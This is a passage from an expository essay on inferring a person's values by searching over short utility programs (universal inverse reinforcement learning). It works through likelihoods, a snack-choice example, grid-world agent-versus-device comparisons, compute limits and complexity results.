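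This generality makes the formula incomputable, and Sezener suggests approximating it or replacing the length-based weights with Schmidhuber's speed prior. Length and time bounds would also make it computable, but if each program can be up to 20 bits long, there are about 2.1 million strings of each kind and about 4.4 trillion pairs. Limiting the combined length to 20 bits reduces this to about 42 million pairs, but each bit used to describe the person's reasoning leaves one fewer to describe their values.

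Turchin and Denkenberger raise five objections to the framework, and bounds can answer only one of them, incomputability. The other four are that it treats behaviour as a complete guide to the reward function, equates that function with the person's values, ignores internal contradictions, and assumes without argument that both programs are simple. The objection about behaviour applies equally to universal IRL, which also relies only on the record of behaviour.

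### Measuring the fit

An exact-match test keeps a candidate if every recorded action was among the best available according to that candidate. A candidate that assigns 0 to everything always passes, because it makes all actions equally good, and it is also one of the shortest programs on the list. Requiring the planner to break ties by a fixed rule would avoid this, but the result would then depend on an arbitrary choice of rule.

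A likelihood measures how probable the recorded choices are under each candidate. Orseau and colleagues calculate it for the ε-greedy planner without having to know ε. They average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight, which gives

$$\pi_u(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}) = \Big(\prod_{a_k \in A_k^*} \frac{1}{|A_k^*|}\Big)\Big(\prod_{a_k \notin A_k^*} \frac{1}{|A|-|A_k^*|}\Big)\,\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T_u}^{-1}.$$

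Here T is the number of recorded choices, and $T_u$ is the number of those in which the person took one of the best actions according to u.

Suppose the record has ten choices between two options. A candidate that predicts all ten has a likelihood of 1/11. The candidate that assigns 0 to everything always ties the two options, so its likelihood is 1/11 multiplied by 1/2 for each choice. This is a loss of one bit per choice relative to the candidate that predicts correctly. If the correct candidate is 40 bits longer, it overtakes the all-zero candidate once the record has more than 40 choices.

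A few wrong predictions make little difference when there are few choices to predict. A candidate that predicts eight of ten choices has a likelihood of 1/11 × 1/45, and the factor of 1/45 is equivalent to about 5.5 bits of extra length. It therefore beats a candidate that predicts all ten if it is at least six bits shorter. A candidate that predicts 80 of 100 choices, however, has to be 69 bits shorter than one that predicts them all. This quantifies nigerweiss's objection that human errors end up in the utility function. When a bias accounts for the 20 wrong predictions, a candidate that treats the bias as something the person wants will win if this adds fewer than 69 bits to its length.

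When there are only two options, the formula also gives a candidate the same likelihood if its numbers of right and wrong predictions are swapped. If a candidate u predicts ten out of ten one-off choices correctly, then 1 − u predicts none of them, yet both have a likelihood of 1/11. This happens because the average over ε includes values near 1, which describe someone who almost always picks the worse option. A record of someone choosing coffee over tea every morning therefore supports a preference for tea as well as it supports a preference for coffee, apart from any difference in program length. Limiting ε to values below 1/2 removes the problem. The problem is less severe with more than two options, because the formula divides the probability of a slip among all the worse actions.

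Sezener's exact-match test allows for errors if the search also covers planners, because the agent program can contain a list of exceptions. Specifying which 20 of 100 two-way choices were slips takes about 69 bits, the same as the likelihood penalty, and these bits count toward the length bound. Sezener notes that one could also develop the framework with probabilistic agents and incomplete records.

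The posterior combines the likelihood with the preference for short programs. Orseau and colleagues propose a mixture over all utility functions, and universal IRL is the version in which each has the universal prior's weight:

$$M(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}) = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\, \pi_u(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T})$$

They describe this as inverting AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI starts with such a prior over reward functions as well as environments. Orseau and colleagues only sketch the universal version, and their experiments use four goals in a small grid world.

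Adding the bounds gives a formal statement of the search. Let $U_{l,t}$ be the set of utility programs of at most l bits that finish within t steps on every input the planner gives them. The search calculates, for each u in this set,

$$P(u \mid a_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) = \frac{2^{-\ell(u)}\, \pi_u(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T})}{\sum_{v \in U_{l,t}} 2^{-\ell(v)}\, \pi_v(a_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T})}.$$

The designer can replace the ε-greedy $\pi_u$ with a bounded or biased planner without changing anything else. To search over planners too, the designer adds each planner's length to the exponent and sums over all planners, much as Sezener does.

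These formulas assume that the person pursues the same u throughout. A candidate can describe changing values, but this makes it longer. Orseau and colleagues also try a prior that allows a change of goal at any step k with probability 1/(k+1). If the goal stays the same, the penalty is at most about 6.7 bits over 100 choices. This prior doesn't combine well with the average over ε, so they use 50 fixed values of ε instead.

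Because the posterior always adds up to 1, some candidate will come out on top even if all of them are poor explanations. *Agents and Devices* offers a check. It sets up a rival mixture $M_d$ of "devices", programs that map inputs directly to actions without any utility function. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system pursues a goal is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid a_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) = \frac{M}{M + M_d}.$$

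The paper gives the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go can be stated briefly. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or by its goal. If the device mixture explained a person's record much better than any candidate on the list did, the designer would have reason to distrust all the candidates.

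The comparison between devices and agents depends on how the designer counts planning time. If running time carries no penalty, a device program can contain a planner and a goal, so it never needs to be much longer than the two combined. If slow programs lose weight, devices are penalized for planning time but utility functions are not, and almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$, which gives a 40-bit utility function the weight an 80-bit one would otherwise have. A hard time bound that covers devices and utility programs but not the planner would probably create a similar imbalance.

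### What the search returns

The search takes the least compute if it stops at the first candidate that fits. If it tries programs from shortest to longest, no shorter program fits. In any other order, the first fit could be a table of past choices that happens to come early. Stopping early requires a threshold for a good enough fit. A search for the highest posterior has to continue, because a longer candidate may fit well enough to make up for its length.

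Returning a single candidate also discards the uncertainty. The sandwich drone asked where to deliver because it still considered both places possible. If it had kept only the more probable utility function, it would have flown to the workplace without asking.

A weighted mixture keeps all the candidates and averages their numbers, but the candidates have to share a scale. One of the two breakfast functions assigns 5, 2 and 0 to coffee, tea and nothing, and the other assigns 5, 4 and 0. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, tea is worth 2.4 on average and the coin flip for coffee or nothing is worth 2.5, so a machine choosing for the person takes the flip. Multiplying the second function by ten doesn't change the preferences it describes, but tea is then worth 9.6 and the flip only 7, so the machine takes the tea.

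Universal IRL limits utilities to between 0 and 1, but a function that runs from 0 to 0.5 still counts for half as much as one with the same preferences that runs from 0 to 1. The designer could rescale every candidate so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. But if a candidate rates one strange outcome extremely highly, rescaling will squeeze its other utilities close together and reduce its influence on ordinary choices.

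The candidates in the mixture may agree on the whole record and differ about everything else. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict the rest from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx argues that values have a rational structure that makes it possible to infer some from others. For example, someone who values their health and learns that a vaccine protects it will probably value the vaccine too, even if they have never had to choose one. If he's right, the preference for short programs should help, because a few basic values and a rule for deriving the others take less space than a long list. But the derivation also depends on what the person believes about vaccines, so the candidate or the planner has to contain those beliefs.

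Sezener suggests inferring the values of several people whom society regards as good, removing those that make sense only for biological beings, and giving a machine a mixture of the rest. For instance, a robot should want people to have food but should not want to eat. Sezener leaves open how to do this. It would be particularly hard with the output of a program search, because a short program need not keep the value of eating in a separate part that someone could find and remove.

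## A small search worked through

A search for someone's snack preferences is small enough to do by hand. Each snack has or lacks each of three features: sweet, healthy and cheap. A candidate utility function gives each feature a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and a snack's utility is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Under the candidate (1, 1, 0), for example, a snack that is both sweet and healthy is worth 2, a snack with only one of these features is worth 1, and price makes no difference.

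Each candidate can be written as a program by encoding a weight of 0 as 0, a weight of 1 as 10, and a weight of −1 as 11. Then (0, 0, 0) is the 3-bit string 000 and (1, 1, 0) is the 5-bit string 10100. There is one candidate of 3 bits, six of 4 bits, twelve of 5 bits and eight of 6 bits, for a total of 27. A search through every string of up to 6 bits would test 127 strings, 100 of which are not candidates. Under the universal prior, the prior weights of the 27 candidates add up to exactly 1, since 1/8 + 6/16 + 12/32 + 8/64 = 1. All the candidates finish after a few steps, so the time bound has no effect here.

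The record contains five choices:

| Choice | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pastry (sweet) | Crackers (cheap) | (1, 0, −1) |
| 2 and 3 | Salad (healthy) | Crackers (cheap) | (0, 1, −1) |
| 4 | Candy (sweet, cheap) | Cheese (none of the three) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 5 | Cereal bar A (sweet, cheap) | Cereal bar B (sweet, healthy, cheap) | (0, −1, 0) |

In the fifth choice, the only sign that bar B is healthier is a label too long to read in the shop.

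A candidate's total for a choice is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the matching number in the last column. A positive total means the candidate predicts the choice, a negative total means it predicts the opposite, and zero is a tie. For (1, 1, 0) the totals are 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1, so it predicts every choice except the cereal bars.

### Looking for an exact match

If ties count as fits, four candidates pass: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −1, −1). A search from shortest to longest stops at (0, 0, 0), the constant function, under which the person doesn't care what they eat.

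If ties do not count, no combination of weights fits the choices. The fifth choice requires a negative weight for healthy, which has to be −1. The second and third choices then require a weight for cheap below −1, and the list has none.

A longer list would solve this, but not helpfully. If weights could run from −3 to 3, the candidate (3, −1, −2) would predict all five choices without a tie. It describes someone who loves sweet food, dislikes healthy food and dislikes cheap food even more. The person chose salad twice, and under this candidate the reason both times was a dislike of cheap crackers.

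### Allowing for random slips

Suppose instead that the planner picks the better snack 90 per cent of the time, slips 10 per cent of the time, and tosses a coin when two snacks tie. Each correct prediction then multiplies a candidate's likelihood by 0.9, each wrong one by 0.1, and each tie by 0.5. For "sweet only", (1, 0, 0), the likelihood is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.10125,$$

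and multiplying by the prior weight of $2^{-4}$ gives 0.0063. For "sweet and healthy", (1, 1, 0), the likelihood is $0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 0.0656$, and the prior weight of $2^{-5}$ reduces this to 0.0021. The table gives these figures for six of the candidates, along with their shares of the total over all 27. The last two columns use a different planner, which the next subsection explains.

| Candidate | Bits | Weight, random slips | Share | Weight, guess on label | Share |
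|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) sweet only | 4 | 0.0063 | 24% | 0.0063 | 15% |
| (1, 0, −1) sweet and not cheap | 5 | 0.0057 | 22% | 0.0057 | 13% |
| (0, 0, 0) constant | 3 | 0.0039 | 15% | 0.0039 | 9% |
| (0, 0, −1) not cheap | 4 | 0.0023 | 9% | 0.0023 | 5% |
| (1, 1, 0) sweet and healthy | 5 | 0.0021 | 8% | 0.0103 | 24% |
| (0, 1, 0) healthy only | 4 | 0.0013 | 5% | 0.0063 | 15% |

"Sweet only" wins with two correct predictions and three ties. "Sweet and healthy" makes four correct predictions, but its one mistake is penalized more than the three ties combined, and it is also slightly longer. A machine that used "sweet only" to choose between salad and crackers for this person would choose at random.

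No slip rate gives "sweet and healthy" more weight than "sweet only". If the slip rate is ε, the weight of "sweet and healthy" divided by that of "sweet only" is $4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is at most 0.59, when ε is 1/3.

More data of the same kind does not help either. If the person makes the same five choices again, "sweet and not cheap" has the highest weight, at 0.0010 against 0.0006 for "sweet only". It also has the highest likelihood of all 27 candidates, so its share of the total weight approaches 100 per cent with further repetitions. If the person wants sweet and healthy snacks but can't read the label, the search converges on a wrong answer.

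*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) uses a similar set-up. It also adds up the utilities of an option's attributes, but in its planner slips become rarer as the difference in utility grows. In one worked example, a person chooses candy X over candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2, so there are eight candidate utility functions. The prior probability that a candy is worth 2 is 0.4, and after the choice this rises to 0.56 for X.

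In the first experiment, 85 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for X, or a tolerance for X when the options were electric shocks. The model's rankings correlated with the students' at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, so people seem to make inferences of this kind. The people making the choices were hypothetical, so the experiment couldn't test whether the inferred preferences were correct.

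### Changing the planner

Now suppose the planner guesses whenever a label is too long to read. The fifth choice then multiplies every candidate's likelihood by 0.5, so it no longer favours any of them. "Sweet and healthy" is the only one of the 27 candidates that predicts the other four choices without a tie. Its weight rises from 0.0021 to 0.0103, which puts it first. The combined share of the candidates with a positive weight for healthy rises from 17 to 52 per cent, although the candidates, their prior weights and the recorded choices have not changed.

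The designer of this planner has to know which labels the person couldn't read. Someone who reads the label on bar B and takes bar A anyway would produce the same record, and the first planner would model that person better. Distinguishing the two people would require recording something more, such as how long each one looked at the label.

Evans and his co-authors found a similar reversal with a planner that gives in to temptation. They gave their model three trips by a person choosing where to eat. The person went to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided passing a donut shop. A planner without temptation implies that the person prefers donuts and that the café trip was noise. If the planner can be tempted, the detour makes sense as a way to avoid the donuts, and the model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.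 Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent also inferred a preference for the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so this is not a clear majority.

Suppose the search also includes a planner that picks the snack with the lowest utility, with the same slips and the same guess on the label. Paired with this planner, (−1, −1, 0) makes exactly the same predictions as (1, 1, 0) does with the ordinary one. It is also 5 bits long, so its weight is also 0.0103. No amount of data can therefore distinguish a person who likes sweet and healthy snacks and picks what they like from a person who hates them and picks what they hate.

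Every candidate has a mirror image of this kind. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the general result, of which this is an instance. If the two planners start out equally probable, they remain equally probable whatever the person chooses. Averaging over all the pairs then gives every snack a utility of 0, so a machine that acts on the average has no reason to prefer one snack to another. The designer can avoid this by giving the minimising planner a low prior probability, but the record cannot support that assumption about people.

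### Four goals in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues ran a search of about this size on movements instead of purchases. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The experimenter steers the triangle along a path, and the program assesses whether the path looks like that of an agent with a goal or a device that reacts to its surroundings.

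The agent side has four candidate utility functions, one for each balloon, each with a prior probability of 1/4. Each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. For each utility function, the program works out the best moves from every square, then scores the path with the ε-greedy planner.

A device sees only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move. It can see six things (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and has four possible last moves, which makes 24 situations. A device is a table that gives one of four moves for each situation, so there are $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, tables. A formula based on counts gives their combined prediction, so the program doesn't have to go through them one by one. In a new situation, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle then makes the same move each time the situation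 comes up, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

The results are negative log likelihoods, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each side assigned to the whole path. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
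| Turning whenever there is a wall in front | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing goals on the way, with one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changing goals on the way, with switching allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Starting from even odds, the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and running in circles favours a device by almost 300 million to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon still favours an agent, by about 98,000 to 1, even though it is nearly twice as long as necessary. The balloon is hard to reach, and a device that can see only one square ahead has trouble explaining how the triangle got there at all. (For the wall-following path, the posterior in the paper implies a smaller gap than the two likelihoods do,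 but the device wins either way.)

The random path shows why a designer should check the likelihoods as well as the posterior. The posterior gives a device a probability of 92 per cent, but only because the agent fits the path worse than the device does. Both fit it worse than a model that gives every move a probability of 1/4, which would score 138.6.

In the path with a change of goals, the triangle heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before reaching the first. If the agent is assumed to have a single fixed goal, much of this path looks like a mistake, and the device is favoured over the agent by about a trillion to one. Allowing the goal to change improves the agent's score by almost 62, which is enough to favour the agent instead. As in the snack example, an assumption about how a goal leads to behaviour determines the answer.

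The idea of letting goals change comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). They showed people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and asked how likely each goal was at various points. When people judged the goal as the dot moved, a model with changing goals correlated with their answers at 0.97, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. When they judged it after seeing the whole path, the figures were 0.95 and 0.57. But a simple rule based only on the latest movement scored 0.96 and 0.91 in the two tasks, so most of the improvement over a fixed goal doesn't require the full changing-goal model.

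### From four goals to all programs

The grid-world results support some parts of the proposal. The likelihood can identify a goal even when someone pursues it badly, and a short list of goals can beat an enormous number of reactive rules when the path leads to a destination. They also show that the calculation is easy once the goals are listed and the best moves are known.

But Orseau and colleagues wrote the four goals themselves and gave them equal weight, so the experiment didn't test the preference for short programs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) says the method uses a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which is true of the universal version the researchers propose but not of their experiments.

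The verdicts might also change with a longer list of candidates. None of the four goals rewards running in circles, which is partly why the agent side did badly on that path. A utility function that rewarded each step of the circle could predict all 25 moves, giving it a likelihood of 1/26, or a score of 3.26. Each bit of its length would add 0.69. If it were no longer than 21 bits, its total would be below the device's 18.01, and the triangle would count as an agent that wants to run in circles. A search over all programs would include such functions but also more elaborate devices, so it's hard to predict which side would win.

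The four goals are also easy to tell apart, since each balloon is in a different place. A full list of goals would contain many variations on each, such as reaching the magenta balloon, reaching it by a particular corridor, or reaching the corner where it is. All three could predict the same path. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls this the demarcation problem: how to distinguish a system directed toward one goal from one directed toward a more finely specified goal. The universal prior would favour whichever version has the shortest program, but an experiment with four balloons can't show how often the shortest version is the right one.

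*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an open-ended search. It used a language model to write Python programs to explain what someone had done in a grid world, then weighted the programs with the same kind of slip likelihood. The method predicted human players' next moves better than a method that infers goals and beliefs, and about as well as other people did. But these programs map observations to actions, so they are devices rather than utility functions. People still predicted moves much better than the method on some tasks that depended on a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

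## What the search costs

The running time of the search is the product of four numbers. There are about $2^{l+1}$ candidates, and the search checks each one against n recorded choices. For each choice, the planner evaluates B possible futures, and each evaluation runs the candidate's program for up to t steps. The total is

$$C = 2^{l+1}\cdot n\cdot B\cdot t.$$

A planner that goes through every possible future $h$ steps ahead considers $B = (|A|\,|O|)^h$ futures, where $|A|$ is the number of actions available at each step and $|O|$ is the number of possible observations.

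Suppose the record contains 1,000 choices and each program may run for a million computation steps, which takes a laptop about a thousandth of a second. The person plans five time steps ahead, with four possible actions and four possible observations at each. B is then $16^5$, or about a million, and checking one candidate against the whole record takes $10^3 \times 10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{15}$ computation steps.

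Only l and h are exponents in this formula. Doubling the record or the time bound increases the computation as much as adding one bit to the program length. Each extra step of look-ahead multiplies the computation by 16, the same as adding four bits, so planning ten steps ahead instead of five increases it as much as adding 20 bits.

### What a training run could search

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI systems, estimated that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train Grok 4, the largest figure Epoch had published by September 2025. Suppose each operation could run one step of a candidate program. This is a generous assumption, because simulating one step of a universal machine usually takes several operations. The same number of operations could then run $5 \times 10^{11}$ candidates for $10^{15}$ steps each, which is enough to test every program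 up to about 38 bits long.

A search for an exact match can drop a candidate at its first wrong prediction. With four actions, a candidate that predicts at random survives each choice with probability 1/4, so the search checks it against 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 choices on average, instead of 1,000. This raises the limit to about 47 bits. That figure is slightly optimistic, because not all bad candidates predict at random. The constant function never makes a wrong prediction if ties count as fits, and many longer programs compute the same function. If one candidate in a hundred survives the whole record, the average rises to about 11 choices and the limit falls by three bits. A search that uses likelihoods can't stop at the first mistake, but it can drop a candidate that has fallen too far behind to catch up.

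Larger computing budgets help very little. If they grow fivefold every year, the limit on program length rises by about 2.3 bits a year. Running the search on many machines at once shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of operations.

Physics also limits the number of operations. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* uses a theorem that a system with average energy E can perform at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ elementary operations per second, where $\hbar$ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Applying this to all the matter within reach over the roughly ten billion years since the big bang gives at most about $10^{120}$ operations. Lloyd estimates that all the world's computers had performed no more than $10^{31}$ in the two years before he wrote, around 2001. He counts 100,000 elementary operations for every tick of a computer's clock, so treating each operation as a step again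 overestimates the number of steps.

| Budget | Operations | Longest programs, whole record checked | Longest programs, stopping at first mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 38 bits | 47 bits |
| All computers, two years to about 2001 | $10^{31}$ | 52 bits | 62 bits |
| The universe so far | $10^{120}$ | 348 bits | 357 bits |

At fivefold growth per year, getting from 47 bits to 357 would take more than 130 years. Waiting longer after that would not help much. *Universal Limits on Computation* calculates that in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, the computation still available to any observer is finite and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past. Even ten times that figure would add only 3.3 bits.

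A quantum computer could search longer programs than the table suggests. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, finds one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, which roughly doubles the program length, in bits, that a search can cover. With $10^{120}$ operations, it could cover programs of about 700 bits, even if every check took the full $10^{15}$ steps.

### Adding planners or proofs

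These figures assume that the designer has already chosen a planner. Sezener's joint search has to try pairs of programs, each made up of a utility function and a planner. If each pair takes as long to check as one candidate did before, the 47-bit budget covers about 23 bits for each program, and the universe's $10^{120}$ operations cover about 178 bits for each. Choosing the planner in advance makes the search smaller, but the designer may choose the wrong one.

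A planner with human limits is more realistic than a perfect one and takes less computation. Someone who compares only ten possible futures before choosing has B = 10 instead of a million, which raises the limit from 47 bits to about 64.

Using AIXItl as the planner takes far more computation, because its search for proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps for proofs of $l_P$ bits. If each step takes one operation, the Grok 4 budget covers proofs of up to about 76 bits, which is less than ten characters of text. A proof that short would have to identify a program and show that it never overestimates its own value after any possible history. Even $10^{120}$ operations cover proofs of only about 48 characters. Repeating the proof search for every candidate utility function of up to 20 bits leaves seven characters per proof on the Grok 4 budget.

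Hutter uses RSA, a standard form of encryption, to show that a short program can take a long time to run. Someone who knows the public key can in principle recover the message by splitting a large number into its prime factors. A very short program does this, so AIXI would need little data to learn it, but the program is extremely slow. AIXItl could find the factors once during its set-up and decrypt easily from then on, though Hutter adds that no practical set-up time would be enough.

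### How many bits do human values need?

At eight bits per character, 47 bits hold just under six characters of ordinary text, and 357 bits hold about 45. The phrase "pleasure minus pain" takes 152 bits, and a program that used it would still need a way to compute both quantities from a person's history.

The count depends on what the programming language already contains. Suppose the designer builds in 65,536 concepts, such as "health" and "promise", each with a working definition. A program can then refer to any of them in 16 bits, so 47 bits are enough for two concepts and 357 bits for 22. Alternatively, the designer could pick 15 features of an outcome and have the search find only a three-bit weight for each. That takes 45 bits, which is within the Grok 4 budget, but the designer has then decided which 15 things a person can care about.

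One argument tries to bound the length of human values using the genome, which has about 3.1 billion positions. Each holds one of four chemical letters, so the genome contains about 6.2 billion bits. The argument is that people inherit the machinery that forms their values, so the inherited part of those values can't need more bits than the genome has. It may need far fewer, since the genome also describes the rest of the body. But values also depend on upbringing, language and experience, none of which is in the genome. A genome also needs a living cell and a womb to produce a person, so a program would have to simulate those too, which it could not do in a million steps.

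Hutter worries that evolution's enormous amount of computation may have put information into human genes that no simple formula could recover efficiently. One could copy this information from genes or brains into an AI system, but then the important part would not have come from the formula. Hutter is discussing intelligence, but the same worry applies to values. If evolution determined human values through a long series of accidents, a search would have to rediscover the results bit by bit.

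*Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* gives a much larger figure for the brain, tens of petabytes, or at least $8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, but provides no source or calculation. Even if the figure is right, it covers everything a brain stores, including how to ride a bicycle and what an old classmate looked like. It may therefore be an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe someone's values, but not an estimate of that number.

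Many AI safety researchers argue that human values are complex. De Font-Reaulx illustrates their view with a list of things people care about, including fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool, which have no obvious common principle. This variety is weak evidence that a program specifying human values is long, because a short program can produce varied output that looks patternless, such as the digits of π.

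De Font-Reaulx himself, who thinks that people derive many of their values from others, writes the value of an outcome o as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. Suppose having the flu is worth −100, not having it is worth 0, and a vaccine cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. The expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to someone who gets no other benefit from it. De Font-Reaulx is likewise confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value.

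A candidate that has to contain the facts about scorpions and vaccines may be longer than one that just lists the values. If the designer supplies a model of the world that every candidate can consult, only the basic values count towards the length bound. Hutter similarly points out that if AIXI receives extra knowledge in the first cycle, it only has to learn what that knowledge leaves open. But a candidate limited to a million steps can read at most a million symbols of the model, so the model would need a good index.

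De Font-Reaulx does not say how many basic values there are. He cites neuroscience that explains motivation by a common currency of subjective value, but this is compatible with there being many basic values. He also regards the simplest possibility, that pleasure and pain are the only basic values, as empirically implausible.

Suppose there are ten basic values, each encoded as a 16-bit built-in concept with an eight-bit weight. They would take 240 bits, even if the rule for deriving other values and the model of the world were already given. If available computation grew fivefold each year, the search would gain about 2.3 bits a year and need more than 80 years to get from 47 bits to 240. Twenty basic values would take 480 bits, more than a conventional search could cover with all the computation in the universe's history. A 47-bit search could still run, but it would return only the best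 approximation of what someone wants that fits in a program about as long as six characters of text.

### Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the exponent?

Listing every program is only one way to find a short program that fits. Complexity theory addresses whether any algorithm could do much better. A problem is called tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Exponential growth is much faster. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps for n observations, which is about $10^{30}$ steps for 100 observations and $10^{150}$ for 500.

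NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

Ko posed a problem very close to program search in *On the Complexity of Learning Minimum Time-Bounded Turing Machines*. The problem is to decide whether any program within a given size bound and time bound accepts every string in one given set and rejects every string in another. This is program search for a person who looks one step ahead if each string describes a choice between two options and accepting it means taking the first. Adding a short comparison to a utility function gives a program that predicts the choice. Conversely, such a program becomes a utility function if it gives 1 to the predicted option and 0 to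 the other.

Ko couldn't classify the problem exactly, but showed that a large family of standard proof techniques could not establish that it is NP-hard. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard, using a randomized reduction. The result also covers approximate answers, because it is NP-hard to distinguish a record that some program of s bits explains perfectly from one on which every program does barely better than a coin toss. This remains true even if the programs in the second case can be longer than s bits by a factor that grows with the length of the inputs, and have no time limit.

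In Hirahara's hard cases, ordinary linear algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the whole record. The hard part is deciding whether a short program can express such a rule. This matters for program search, which relies on brevity to exclude tables of past choices.

Rich and colleagues study a more general problem, in which a scientist tries to explain someone's behaviour from perfect observations. In one of their examples, which is close to the search for values, each person has a utility function and picks any option whose utility reaches some minimum. The scientist has to find an explanation that fits the data and is no longer than a fixed bound. Without the bound, the problem is uncomputable for some languages in which the scientist might write the explanation. The bound makes it computable for every language, but it remains intractable for some, including some in which every explanation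 describes a function that a computer can evaluate quickly. Better data can't fix this, because the observations are already free of error. A designer may still be able to choose a language that makes the search easy, like the one with 27 candidates for the snack example, but a language that can express every computable utility function probably won't.

### Why goal inference can still be fast

People infer each other's goals in seconds, so at least some cases must be easy. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, examines the three models that Baker and colleagues tested with a dot moving through a maze. He finds them all tractable but too specific, because the dot has only one goal at a time and people often have several. In his example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and sees him go to the kitchen, put back a sour apple and take a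 candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet.

Blokpoel extends the model to several goals and proves that this version is intractable. If the son may or may not have each of 10 possible goals, there are 1,024 combinations, and with 50 goals there are about $10^{15}$. He argues that accepting an approximate answer does not easily solve this, because even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable for models of this general kind. If people do use some approximation, it is the better model of how they think, and researchers still have to show that it is fast enough.

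He then looks for the features of the input that make the problem hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature κ if some algorithm solves it in $O(f(\kappa)\,n^{\alpha})$ steps, where n is the size of the input, α is a constant, and f may grow exponentially or faster. If κ stays small, the algorithm can handle large inputs. For example, κ could be the number of possible goals. When there are few, an algorithm can try every combination, and scoring each one is quick because the model specifies the probability of every observed move. *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of analysis to explain how people can infer goals so fast.

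Program search has the same form. Its running time, $2^{l+1} \cdot n \cdot B \cdot t$, grows exponentially with the length bound and the planning horizon but only linearly with the length of the record. If some short program described human values, and people planned only a few steps ahead, the search could feasibly process a lifetime of choices. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* notes that exponential growth may be manageable if the exponent stays small. The estimates of the length of a program describing human values give little reason to expect a small exponent here.

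### The cost of planning with hidden information

The factor B is also hard to reduce in general. If a person can see everything that matters about their situation, a planner can work backwards from the last step and store the best action for each situation, so it doesn't have to list every possible future. Its running time is polynomial in the number of situations. But people usually see only part of their situation, and then the best action may depend on everything they have observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that in this case, finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe that it contains harder problems too.

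Working out what someone believes can be just as hard. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) model reasoning about other people's minds in a logic that tracks how events change what each person knows. They show that checking whether a statement holds in such a model is PSPACE-hard, even under restrictions that simplify the model. If a person's choices depend on what they thought others knew, a designer may therefore face a hard problem before inferring the person's utility function.

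These results apply to planners that always get the right answer. If the best plan takes too long to compute, the person almost certainly didn't compute it either, so a planner that reproduces their shortcuts doesn't have to find it. But the designer then has to find out what the shortcuts are.

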